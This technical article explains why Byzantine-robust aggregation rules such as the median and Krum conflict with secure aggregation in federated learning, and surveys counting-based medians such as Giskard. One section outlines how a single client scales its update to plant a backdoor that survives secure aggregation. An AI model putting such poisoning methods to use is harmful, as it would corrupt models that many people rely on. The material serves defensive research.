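# The conflict between Byzantine-robust aggregation and secure aggregation in federated learning

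## Federated learning, hidden sums and malicious clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients to improve the model.

The model changes that clients send in federated learning can reveal the data behind them, so secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols, lets the server learn only their sum. A faulty or malicious client can also send changes that ruin the model, so Byzantine-robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule, such as the median, whose result a limited number of bad clients cannot move far. The two methods conflict because the server has to compare the clients' individual contributions to compute a median, and secure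 aggregation hides those contributions from it.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, a vector $w_t$ of $d$ numbers. Each chosen client $k$ makes several passes over its own $n_k$ training examples, adjusting the model in small steps that lower its error on them. The client then returns its update $\Delta_k$, the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the old model:

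$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen clients and $n_S$ is the total number of examples they hold. Then the next round begins. Because each client takes multiple gradient steps before sending back its result, training needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than it did with one gradient step per round.

The raw data never leave the client, but a single update can still reveal them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Such a model commonly has parameters whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed a particular word, so the non-zero entries of an update show which words the user typed. The server does not need individual updates, because it can compute its step from two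 sums, $\sum n_k \Delta_k$ and $\sum n_k$.

### Secure aggregation by pairwise masks

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, published the full version of a protocol that gives the server such totals and no more. Each client first scales and rounds its update into a vector $x_u$ of whole numbers between 0 and $R-1$, and all arithmetic from then on is modulo $R$, with $R$ large enough that the true sum never wraps around. Every pair of clients $u < v$ then agrees on a random vector $s_{u,v}$, the mask. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its update and the higher-numbered client subtracts it, so client $u$ sends

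$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

In an example with three clients, each client's update is a single number and $R = 100$. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 75, and clients 2 and 3 share 18.

| Client | Update | Masks | Total | Message (modulo 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | + 40 + 75 | 117 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 | − 40 + 18 | −19 | 81 |
| 3 | 10 | − 75 − 18 | −83 | 17 |

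The server adds 17, 81 and 17 and gets 115, which is 15 modulo 100, the sum of 2, 3 and 10. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The server can work out nothing about the updates from the separate messages except their sum. Updates of 9, 1 and 5 with masks of 30, 78 and 10 would have produced the same three messages. So would any other updates that add up to 15, and the number of mask choices that produce these messages is the same for each set of updates.

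Real updates have millions of entries, so sending a mask of that length to every other client would use far too much bandwidth. Each pair of clients instead agrees on a short seed using Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Each client publishes a public key through the server and keeps the matching private key. The two clients each combine their own private key with the other's public key to compute the same seed, which the server cannot compute. A pseudorandom generator then expands the seed into a full-length mask.

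Phones also lose their connection. If client 3 disappears before sending its message, the server gets 17 + 81 = 98 instead of 2 + 3 = 5, because the masks 75 and 18 don't cancel. To allow recovery, each client initially splits its private key into shares and gives one to every other client. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, but $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about it. When client 3 drops out, the remaining clients send the server their shares of its key, and the server recomputes the two masks and subtracts their sum, 93, from 98 to get 5.

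This repair can expose a slow client's update. Suppose client 3's message, 17, arrives after the server has rebuilt that client's masks. The server adds 93 and gets 110, or 10 modulo 100, which is client 3's update. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask generated from its own seed, and distributes shares of that seed too. With private masks of 11, 62 and 35, the messages become 28, 43 and 52. At the end of the round, the server must declare each client present or dropped. It may collect shares of the private seed for a present client or shares of the key for a dropped one, but an honest client never hands over both for the same client. If all three are present, the server adds the messages to get 23 modulo 100, subtracts the private masks (108, or 8 modulo 100) and again gets 15. If the server has declared client 3 dropped and the 52 arrives late, adding 93 gives 45 modulo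 100, and the private mask of 35 still hides the update of 10.

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that if the server and clients all follow the protocol, a server that pools its knowledge with fewer than $t$ clients learns nothing about the remaining clients except the sum of their updates. A larger $t$ protects against more colluding clients but tolerates fewer dropouts, because at least $t$ clients must stay to the end. If $D$ of the $N$ clients drop out and $T$ collude with the server, a suitable $t$ exists only if $N > D + T$. *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2022) states this condition for the protocol.

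The extra traffic is modest. With 16-bit entries, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would unprotected when there are 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, and 1.98 times as much when there are 16,384 clients and about 17 million parameters. The server's computation scales worse, growing in proportion to the number of parameters times the square of the number of clients.

### Byzantine clients and robust rules

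A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through a fault or on purpose. Researchers usually make the pessimistic assumption that such clients collude and know both the server's algorithm and the honest clients' updates.

Against a mean, one is enough. Let four honest clients send 1, 2, 4 and 5, with a mean of 3. A fifth client that wants the server to arrive at −100 sends −512, which brings the total to −500 and the mean to −100. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved the general case in a line. If the server computes a weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ with no weight equal to zero, client $n$ can force any result $U$ by sending

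$$x_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i x_i\Big)$$

Reweighting the clients is therefore no defence. And a sum is precisely what secure aggregation delivers.

A robust rule has to be non-linear. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two simple ones that treat each of the $d$ coordinates separately. With $x_{i,j}$ for coordinate $j$ of client $i$'s update, the coordinate-wise median is

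$$g_j = \operatorname{med}\{x_{1,j}, \dots, x_{n,j}\}$$

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values in each coordinate, with $\beta$ below one half, and averages the set $U_j$ of those that remain:

$$g_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

The median of −512, 1, 2, 4 and 5 is 2. The trimmed mean with $\beta = 1/5$ drops −512 and 5 and gives 7/3, or about 2.33. If the fifth client had sent +512 instead, the median would have been 4 and the trimmed mean about 3.67. No value it could send would push either result outside these limits, so its influence depends on how far apart the honest values are and no longer on the size of the number it sends.

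Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks at whole vectors and returns one of the updates that the clients sent. For $n$ clients of which at most $f$ are Byzantine, it gives each update a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ holds the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $x_i$, and picks the update with the lowest score. In the example with $f=1$, each number's score comes from its two nearest neighbours: 10 for 1, 5 for 2, 5 for 4, 10 for 5, and more than 500,000 for −512. The tie goes to the client with the lower number. The restriction to near neighbours matters. If the score ran over all the updates, one Byzantine client could send a vector far away to drag the centre of the whole set with it, and an accomplice could send that centre and win. A common variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping just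 one.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\operatorname{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^n \lVert z - x_i \rVert$$

Because the distances are not squared, a distant update has no more influence on the result than a near one. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

### The limit of one half

All of these rules need an honest majority. If three of the five clients send 1000 and the two honest ones send 1 and 2, the median and the geometric median are both 1000, and the trimmed mean is 667. Krum with $f=1$ also picks 1000, because the three colluding values are at distance zero from one another.

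No cleverer rule would escape. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule $F$ $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ updates with mean $\bar{x}_S$,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i\in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

The condition covers every such set because the server does not know which clients are honest. Suppose $f = n/2$, and half the clients send 0 while the other half send 1000. All values within each half are identical, so the right-hand side is zero for both halves, and the rule would have to return 0 and 1000 at once.

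Protection weakens well before half the clients are Byzantine. Every robust rule has a coefficient $\kappa$ of at least $f/(n-2f)$. With 100 clients, that minimum is 0.125 for 10 Byzantine clients, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses a bound that shows the same pattern for the geometric median. If Byzantine clients hold a share $\theta$ of the total weight, the median is at most $2(1-\theta)/(1-2\theta)$ times as far from any chosen point as the farthest honest update is. This factor is 2.25 at 10 percent and 51 at 49 percent. The original version of Krum requires $2f+2<n$, which falls slightly short of the limit, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives a small change that extends it to every $f$ below $n/2$.

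The limit applies to the clients in each round, which federated averaging selects at random. If 30 percent of a large population is Byzantine, a sample of ten clients contains at least five Byzantine clients in about 15 percent of rounds. To avoid this, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) had every client take part in every round of their tests in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*.

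### Heterogeneous data

Clients rarely hold similar data, so honest updates differ too. For example, one person's messages do not represent a whole country's, and patients differ between hospitals. If the −512 in the example were replaced by an honest 40, the mean would be 10.4 and the median 4. The median would barely reflect that client's unusual update, even though no attacker is present.

Allouah and colleagues measure heterogeneity by $G^2$, an upper limit on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. If a fraction $f/n$ of the clients is Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee a final error (the squared length of the remaining gradient) below the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$. More training does not remove this error, because the server cannot distinguish a Byzantine update from an honest outlier. The attack called "A Little Is Enough" exploits the spread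 among honest updates. Attackers compute the mean and standard deviation of those updates in each coordinate and place their own values a fraction of a standard deviation from the mean, so that they look honest.

When Li and colleagues ran eight robust rules against five attacks, every rule lost much of its accuracy on heterogeneous data, and some failed even without Byzantine clients. One response is to average updates with one another before applying the robust rule, which shrinks the differences between honest updates. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing robust federated learning, includes four such preparatory steps alongside the robust rules.

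### The present state of robust rules

Researchers are still developing the theory of even the older rules. Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum to Krum, but no one had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. For 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, their formulas give Krum a robustness coefficient of at least 1.2, and MultiKrum one between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages 90 updates. No rule can have a coefficient below 0.125, so there may be room for improvement.

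The definition of $\kappa$ compares a rule's error with the total variance of the honest updates over all coordinates. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) compares the error with the largest variance in any one direction, which can be smaller by a factor of $d$. By this stricter measure, the worst-case error of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median grows with $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 33,000 for a model with $2^{30}$ parameters. The paper's own rule, RandEigen, also starts from the individual updates. It repeatedly finds the direction in which they spread most and removes those that lie far out along it. Its error bound does not grow with $d$, and its running time is nearly proportional to $nd$, the size of the input. The proof assumes that less than one twelfth of the updates are corrupted, but the rule still worked in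 experiments with 20 percent corrupted.

### Two threat models

Secure aggregation and robust rules defend against different adversaries, and *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers both. One is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to infer the clients' data from everything it receives, perhaps with the help of some clients. Zhang and colleagues assume that this server does not want to spoil the model, since it benefits from a good one. The other is a group of malicious clients that share whatever they know and want to damage the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it.

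Both models have stronger versions. To guard against a server that lies about which clients have dropped out, Bonawitz and colleagues raise the threshold $t$ from one half of the clients to two thirds. Clients might violate the masking protocol as well as submit a bad update. Pillutla and colleagues reserve the word "Byzantine" for clients that do both, but their method covers only those that submit a bad update and then follow the protocol.

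To withstand both adversaries, a design must let the server evaluate updates that it is not allowed to see. The server cannot use the masked messages for this, because masking changes the distances between updates. With the masked messages 17, 81 and 17, Krum would compute a distance of zero between clients 1 and 3, although their updates were 2 and 10.

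## Why a median or trimmed mean cannot be read off a hidden sum

Researchers often call robust rules and secure aggregation incompatible, but they use the word for several different obstacles. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) gives two: robust rules generally need either access to individual updates or non-linear computation, which is inefficient to do securely. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) simply describes medians as "incompatible with secure aggregation". Protocols can compute the median of hidden values, although that wording may suggest otherwise. Some of the obstacles are arithmetic, and others are a matter of efficiency.

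### The sum does not determine the median

Suppose five clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one round, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 15 in another. The sum is 15 both times, but the median is 3 in the first round and 0 in the second. The trimmed mean, with one value dropped at each end, is also 3 and then 0. A server that receives only the sum cannot distinguish the two rounds, however much computing power it has.

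The sum does not even narrow down the answer. For any number $m$, the five updates $m$, $m$, $m$, $m$ and $15-4m$ add up to 15, and their median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum result with $f=1$ are all $m$. Knowing the range of the updates helps a little. If none of the five is negative, the median can be anything from 0 to 5. It cannot be higher because at least three of the updates are at least as large as the median, and together they cannot exceed 15.

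This obstacle applies to every protocol that fits the definition of secure aggregation, whatever cryptography it uses. To learn the median, a server must receive something other than the sum of the updates.

### Masks destroy order and distance

Besides the sum, the server has each client's masked message. In the three-client example of pairwise masking, the updates 2, 3 and 10 arrived as 17, 81 and 17. Sorting these messages does not reveal the median of the updates, which is 3, because the median of the messages is 17. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the client's update is.

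Simpler defences also fail. Clipping, a common one, shrinks any update that exceeds a set length. If the server capped the message 81 at 50, the total would be 84 instead of 15, because the cap would remove part of the mask. Weighting some clients more than others fails too. Counting client 1 twice gives 17 + 17 + 81 + 17 = 132, or 32 modulo 100, instead of 2 + 2 + 3 + 10 = 17. The masks cancel only if every message enters the total once and unchanged. The server could exclude a client by declaring it dropped and rebuilding its masks, but it can't tell from the messages which client to exclude.

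Separate additive masks destroy the order of the updates, but other ways of hiding numbers can preserve it. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), for example, multiplies all updates by the same secret random number so that a group of servers can still sort them.

### Secure computation can find a median, at a price

Secure multi-party computation is a family of protocols that let several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the result. *SEPIA* (Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, 2009) notes that in theory it works for any function a computer can evaluate. This includes the median, so the conflict is with protocols built for sums. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) calls it unclear whether robust functions are compatible with existing secure aggregation methods. That is too cautious,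 because a protocol that outputs only the sum of the updates cannot deliver a median, while general secure computation can. The open question is whether general secure computation is practical for large models.

In SEPIA, a software library that Burkhart and colleagues wrote for joint network monitoring, servers can add hidden numbers without exchanging any messages. Each participant splits its number into shares and gives one to each of a few servers. Suppose there are three servers and all arithmetic is modulo 101. A participant hides the number 3 in a line that has the value 3 at $x=0$, such as $3+2x$, and gives the servers its values at $x=1$, 2 and 3, which are 5, 7 and 9. One share reveals nothing about the 3, but any two determine the line. A second participant hides 4 in the line $4+5x$ and hands out 9, 14 and 19. Each server then adds its two shares, giving 14, 21 and 28. These lie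 on the line $7+7x$, so the servers now hold shares of the sum, 7.

Multiplication is harder. If each server multiplies its two shares, the results are 45, 98 and 70 (171 modulo 101). They lie on the curve $12+23x+10x^2$, which has the correct value, 12, at $x=0$. Determining this curve takes three shares, and after one more multiplication it would take four, but there are only three servers. So after every multiplication, the servers split their results into new shares, exchange them, and combine them into points on a new line with the same value at $x=0$. With $m$ servers, this takes one round of communication and $m^2$ messages.

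A comparison takes many multiplications. Burkhart and colleagues use a method based on the last binary digit. Modulo 101, doubling a number below 50.5 gives an even number, while doubling a larger one goes past 101, and subtracting 101 leaves an odd number. The last digit of the doubled number therefore shows which half of the range the original lies in. To compare 3 with 4, the servers compute 3 − 4 = −1, which is 100 modulo 101. Doubling gives 200 − 101 = 99, which is odd, so the difference lies in the upper half. Since 3 and 4 both lie in the lower half, the difference must be negative, and 3 is the smaller number. The general method needs this test three times, once for each number and once for the difference. Finding the last digit is hard because no server can see the doubled number. The servers use random numbers that they share bit by bit, and combining these hidden bits takes multiplications.

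With an $l$-bit prime modulus, one comparison takes $24l+5$ multiplications in $2l+10$ rounds. For 32 bits, that is 773 multiplications in 74 rounds. The protocol that Burkhart and colleagues started from needs only 15 rounds but 8,933 multiplications.

Finding a median by sorting requires many such comparisons. The servers must not learn the outcomes, so they have to follow a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps instead of using each outcome to decide what to compare next. A standard sequence for 128 values has 1,471 steps. For a model with a million parameters, this comes to more than a trillion secure multiplications in every training round, while adding up the same updates requires none.

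Later protocols have reduced the time spent waiting for messages more than the total workload. *Communication-Efficient (Client-Aided) Secure Two-Party Protocols and Its Application* (Ohata and Nuida, 2019) reduces a two-party comparison to three rounds of communication. Its protocol also sends 38.4 percent fewer bits than earlier ones, but needs more computation.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, has the same weakness, because its built-in operations include addition and multiplication but not comparison (Choffrut, Sirdey and colleagues, 2023). Their paper, *SABLE*, cites earlier work in which averaging encrypted updates added less than 1 percent to the computation for models of 500,000 parameters. *SABLE*'s own encrypted trimmed mean matched the accuracy of the unencrypted version, but it was designed for no more than 15 clients. Kasyap and colleagues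 also describe comparisons under homomorphic encryption as computationally demanding. To reduce the computation, their servers decrypt values that are still multiplied by the secret random number, then select and filter the updates unencrypted. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) calls encrypted sorting and comparison "notoriously expensive" and avoids sorting by finding the median through repeated counts, which are themselves sums.

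### What an exact median reveals

Even if secure comparison had no overhead, the result would reveal something about the clients. With an odd number of clients, the median in each coordinate is some client's actual value, although it isn't labeled with that client's identity. Krum reveals more because it returns one client's entire update, which the server would see even if the computation were perfectly secure.

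Yu, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?*, worked out the least that computing an exact median must reveal when there is no server. The participants form a network, each holds one number, and they exchange messages until all of them know the median. The adversary controls at least one participant, which follows the protocol, and reads every message the others send. Yu and colleagues proved that this adversary always learns who holds the median and whether each other value lies above or below it.

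The proof works by replaying the protocol with a different input. Suppose five participants hold 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the adversary wants to know whether the fourth might hold 2 instead of 4. If the recorded messages were consistent with a 2, the protocol would have produced the same output, 3, for the inputs 1, 2, 3, 2 and 5. The median of those numbers is 2, so a correct protocol could not have output 3. The same reasoning excludes every value below 3. Values such as 3.5 and 100 remain possible because the median would still be 3. Any change to the third participant's value would alter the median, so the adversary learns that value exactly.

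The corresponding bound for the trimmed mean looks worse. Yu and colleagues compute the trimmed mean by subtracting the $K$ largest and $K$ smallest values from the overall total and averaging the rest. With $K=1$, the two rounds of five updates give (15 − 1 − 5)/3 = 3 and (15 − 0 − 15)/3 = 0. The adversary learns the extreme values, such as the 15, which compromises the privacy of an honest client with unusual data. However, this bound assumes that the protocol outputs the extremes along with the average, and a protocol that released only the trimmed mean could reveal less.

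How far these results apply to federated learning depends on whether the adversary can read all messages, as they assume. Yu and colleagues leave out encrypted channels and secure computation because these require key management and can add substantial overhead. If a protocol encrypts its messages, an eavesdropper cannot replay it in this way. The adversary then learns only the output and what the participants it controls already know, which is the usual standard for secure computation.

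A median can still reveal something more specific than a sum does. Suppose two of five clients collude, and their updates are 1 and 5. They can work out from a sum of 15 that the other three updates add up to 9, but they can work out from a median of 3 that one of those updates is exactly 3.

### Secure aggregation also shelters attackers

Secure aggregation hides the updates of malicious clients as well as honest ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how much damage a single client can do with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In one of their examples, an image classifier works normally except that it labels cars with racing stripes as birds.

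The attack exploits the weakness of weighted sums that Blanchard and colleagues proved, but the attacker does not need to know the honest updates, because they nearly cancel out towards the end of training. In this version of federated learning, the server multiplies the sum of the updates by $\eta/n$, where $n$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ is a step size. The attacker therefore multiplies the difference between the model it wants and the current one by $n/\eta$, which cancels the server's scaling.

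Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One attacker took part in a single round and multiplied its update by 100. The model's accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100 percent and then declined gradually, while its accuracy on ordinary images was unaffected. They also attacked a next-word prediction model trained on posts from about 83,000 Reddit users, where even one of the less durable backdoors remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

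A server that could measure each client's update would easily notice one 100 times longer than it should be. Secure aggregation prevents that measurement but doesn't weaken the attack, because the masks cancel and leave the same sum. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack against the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues and found that a single attacker could plant a backdoor. In further tests, the attacker had to scale up its updates by some minimum factor even when it spread the attack over several rounds. Their own defence relies on this scaling and checks for unusually large sums among random groups of clients.

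These defences need access to individual updates, but they can fail even with it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained malicious models to look normal, and these evaded even fairly sophisticated detectors with access to every update. Krum made the attack more effective because it returns a single update, so an attacker whose update it selects controls the whole step.

### Testing the finished model

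The server could instead test the model that the combined updates produce. Secure aggregation allows this because the server sees the new model. Such testing is a reasonable defence against crude sabotage, which causes a sudden loss of accuracy.

A backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy intact. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) points out that defenders cannot measure how well a backdoor works, because only the attacker knows which inputs trigger it. Zhang and colleagues note that the server may also have no suitable test data.

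Andreina and colleagues therefore ask the clients to test each new model. In each round, randomly chosen clients run the model on their own data, compare its errors in each class with those of earlier models, and vote on whether to accept it. The idea is that a backdoor usually changes the pattern of errors, and that an attacker who has not seen the other clients' data cannot easily prevent this. In tests on two image collections, the method detected up to 100 percent of the attacks, with false alarms in fewer than 5 percent of cases, even though none of the testing clients had examples of the backdoor.

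These results are good, but the method needs an honest majority and a carefully chosen voting threshold, because malicious clients can vote too. It also works best once the model has stabilized, because early in training the errors change a lot from round to round even without an attack. Rejecting a model does not show which client was responsible, so the attacker can try again.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a method in which clients report the new model's error on their own data. The server uses these reports to adjust the reputations of the clients that took part in the previous round, then selects the clients with the best reputations for training. The server needs only the combined model for this, so the method works with secure aggregation. But a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact may not raise the reported errors, and then the attacker's reputation would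 not fall.

Rejecting a model also wastes the work of every honest client in that round. If 1 percent of all clients are malicious and the server selects 100 at random, about 63 percent of rounds include at least one malicious client. If 5 percent are malicious, more than 99 percent of rounds do. In that second case, if malicious clients attack whenever they are selected, a server that can only accept or reject the whole sum would have to discard almost every round. A server that could take the median of the individual updates would still get a usable step.

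## Computing a median through a series of secure sums

A server cannot find the median of the clients' updates from their sum alone, but it can also request sums of other values. It can ask every client a yes-or-no question, add up the answers by secure aggregation, and use the total to choose the next question. A short series of these totals is enough to find a median.

### Bisection by counting

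Suppose five clients hold 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and everyone knows that the values lie between 0 and 128. The server announces a number $p$, the pivot. Each client answers 1 if its value is at most $p$ and 0 otherwise. The clients mask these answers as they would mask an update, so the server learns only

$$\operatorname{count}(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_j \le p]$$

The median is the third-smallest value. If the count is three or more, the median is at most $p$, and the server continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the upper half.

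| Pivot | Count | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 0 to 64 |
| 32 | 4 | 0 to 32 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 to 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

After seven sums, the server has narrowed the median to a value above 2 and no higher than 3. The value 100 affected the result no more than a 5 would have. Each client makes its comparisons on its own device, where its value needs no protection, so the cryptography only has to compute sums.

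Narrowing a range of width $W$ to an interval of width $q$ takes $\lceil \log_2(W/q) \rceil$ sums, so 16-bit precision requires 16. This number doesn't depend on how many coordinates there are, because the server can send one pivot per coordinate and each client can reply with a vector of zeros and ones. With 128 clients, each masked answer takes 8 bits, since a count can reach 128. For a million coordinates, a client therefore sends 16 megabytes in total, compared with 2.9 megabytes for a single secure sum of 16-bit updates. The waiting is probably a greater burden than the extra data. One sum under the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues involves four exchanges with the server (for keys, shares, masked vectors and unmasking), so 16 sums that each start afresh involve 64. Even so, this is far less demanding than sorting the same values under secure computation.

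The same method works for other rules, such as the trimmed mean. Changing the threshold from three to two or four finds the second-smallest or fourth-smallest value. In the example, these values are 2 and 4. One more secure sum, over the clients whose values lie from 2 to 4, gives 9, and dividing by the three clients gives a trimmed mean of 3.

The search is older than federated learning. *Federated Analytics* (2023), a survey, credits Aggarwal and colleagues with the first specialised protocols for finding the $k$-th ranked value in data held by several parties. Those protocols combined binary search with general secure computation for the comparisons.

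### How far a false answer can move the median

Suppose the fifth client is Byzantine and the other four are honest, with values 1, 2, 3 and 4. If nothing restricts its answers, the fifth client can decide every step of the search by submitting 1,000 or −1,000 in place of a 0 or a 1, and the mask will hide this.

If the protocol can enforce answers of 0 or 1, the client can change each count by at most one. If it always answers 1, the count at pivot 2 rises to three and the search ends between 1 and 2. If it always answers 0, the search ends between 2 and 3, as before. It can also give answers that no single value would produce, but this doesn't give it any more influence over the result.

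Touat and colleagues proved that in general, with $n$ clients, $f$ of them Byzantine, the result lies between the honest values ranked $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1 - f$ and $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$, to within $q/2$, where $q$ is the final precision. The lower end of the interval moves up to a pivot only when fewer than $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$ clients answer 1, so fewer than $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$ honest values lie at or below that pivot. The upper end moves down to a pivot only when at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$ clients answer 1. At most $f$ of those answers are false, so at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1 - f$ honest values lie at or below that pivot. With 10 Byzantine clients among 100, the result falls between the 41st and the 51st of the 90 honest values, within the same tolerance.

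This also limits the distance from the honest mean. At least $\lceil n/2 \rceil - f$ honest values are as far from the mean as the search's end point, or farther, and too many distant values would contradict the honest standard deviation $\sigma$. For the result $\hat M$ and the honest mean $\bar x$,

$$|\hat M - \bar x| \le \sqrt{\frac{n-f}{\lceil n/2 \rceil - f}}\;\sigma + \frac{q}{2}$$

For 10 Byzantine clients among 100, the square root is 1.5, and its square, 2.25, acts as the robustness coefficient $\kappa$. The guarantee is therefore the same kind as an ordinary median's, and counting adds only the small term $q/2$.

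### Giskard

Giskard, which Touat and colleagues published in June 2026, is a complete system built on this search. It has no central server. Participants train on their own data and also do the server's work in small, randomly chosen committees arranged as a tree.

For each pivot, a participant compares its update with the pivot in every coordinate and splits each answer into shares for the members of a committee at the bottom of the tree. The participant uses verifiable secret sharing, which lets the members detect inconsistent shares. The committee then checks each hidden answer $b$ by computing $b(1-b)$ and revealing only this product, which is zero exactly when $b$ is 0 or 1. It replaces any answer that fails the check with 0, adds up the answers, and passes the hidden subtotal to the committee above it. The root committee adds random noise to the grand total, reveals the noisy count,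 and sends the next pivot back down the tree.

The check takes one secure multiplication per answer. For 128 participants and 16 pivots, that is 2,048 multiplications per coordinate, compared with more than a million for sorting. Generating the noise takes further multiplications.

A median can withstand almost half of its inputs being false, but Giskard requires fewer than a quarter of the participants to be Byzantine. The lower limit comes from the multiplications. If up to $\tau$ members of a committee may be corrupt, the shares of each number lie on a curve of degree $\tau$, and multiplying two numbers gives a curve of twice that degree, as in SEPIA. Recovering that curve takes $2\tau+1$ points if all are correct, and two more for each false point. Since up to $\tau$ points may be false, a committee needs at least $4\tau+1$ members. The proof also assumes that the attacker chooses whom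 to corrupt before the committees form, so it does not cover an attacker who waits and then takes over the root committee.

The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the published results depend only slightly on any one participant. Its variance on each count is $K/2\rho$, where $K$ is the total number of counts over all coordinates, pivots and training rounds, and a smaller $\rho$ means stronger privacy. For one round with a million coordinates, 16 pivots and $\rho = 1$, the standard deviation is about 2,800, which is larger than any possible count among 1,000 participants but only 0.3 percent of the total if there are a million participants. Over a hundred rounds, it would be ten times larger. Touat and colleagues treat the resulting error in rank as additional Byzantine participants, so stronger privacy reduces the number of real ones the method can tolerate.

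Touat and colleagues implemented the components, counted the data each one sends and receives, and used these counts to calculate the total load for networks of up to a million participants. With 10 percent of participants Byzantine, the busiest participant handles 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. The load grows only 5.1-fold when the network grows a thousandfold, whereas the load on a single committee serving everyone would grow about 572-fold. With 1 percent Byzantine and a million participants, the tree reduces the heaviest load by a factor of 722.

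But these figures are for the median of one number, found in ten steps. At the assumed speed of one gigabit per second, transferring 1.99 terabytes takes more than four hours. The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so a model with a million of them would require about two million terabytes per round. If 20 percent of participants are Byzantine, the committees have to be much larger, and the busiest participant has to transfer 3.09 petabytes even for a single number. Giskard scales well with the number of participants, but on these figures it is far from practical for a large model.

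Touat and colleagues tested accuracy without the cryptography. In one set of tests, 25 of 100 participants were Byzantine and knew all the honest updates. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the counting median reached 96 percent accuracy under an attack called Fall of Empires when the data were moderately heterogeneous, and the trimmed mean reached 97 percent. When about half the participants drew at least three quarters of their examples from a single digit, the counting median fell to 18 percent and the trimmed mean to 47 percent. CAF, a more elaborate filter, still reached 97 percent, but its repeated calculations on the spread of the updates are impractical for Giskard's committees.

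The second set of tests added noise and had 11,850 participants, 24 percent of them Byzantine. With Giskard's median, accuracy stayed near 91 percent against attackers who reversed the sign of their updates. At the strictest privacy level, it was about 56 percentage points higher than with methods in which each participant adds noise to its own update. Adding noise before aggregation makes honest updates differ more, so attackers can deviate further without standing out. Under the Fall of Empires attack, at the loosest privacy level, Giskard reached 63.1 percent accuracy and the best alternative reached 16 percent.

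### The geometric median by weighted averages

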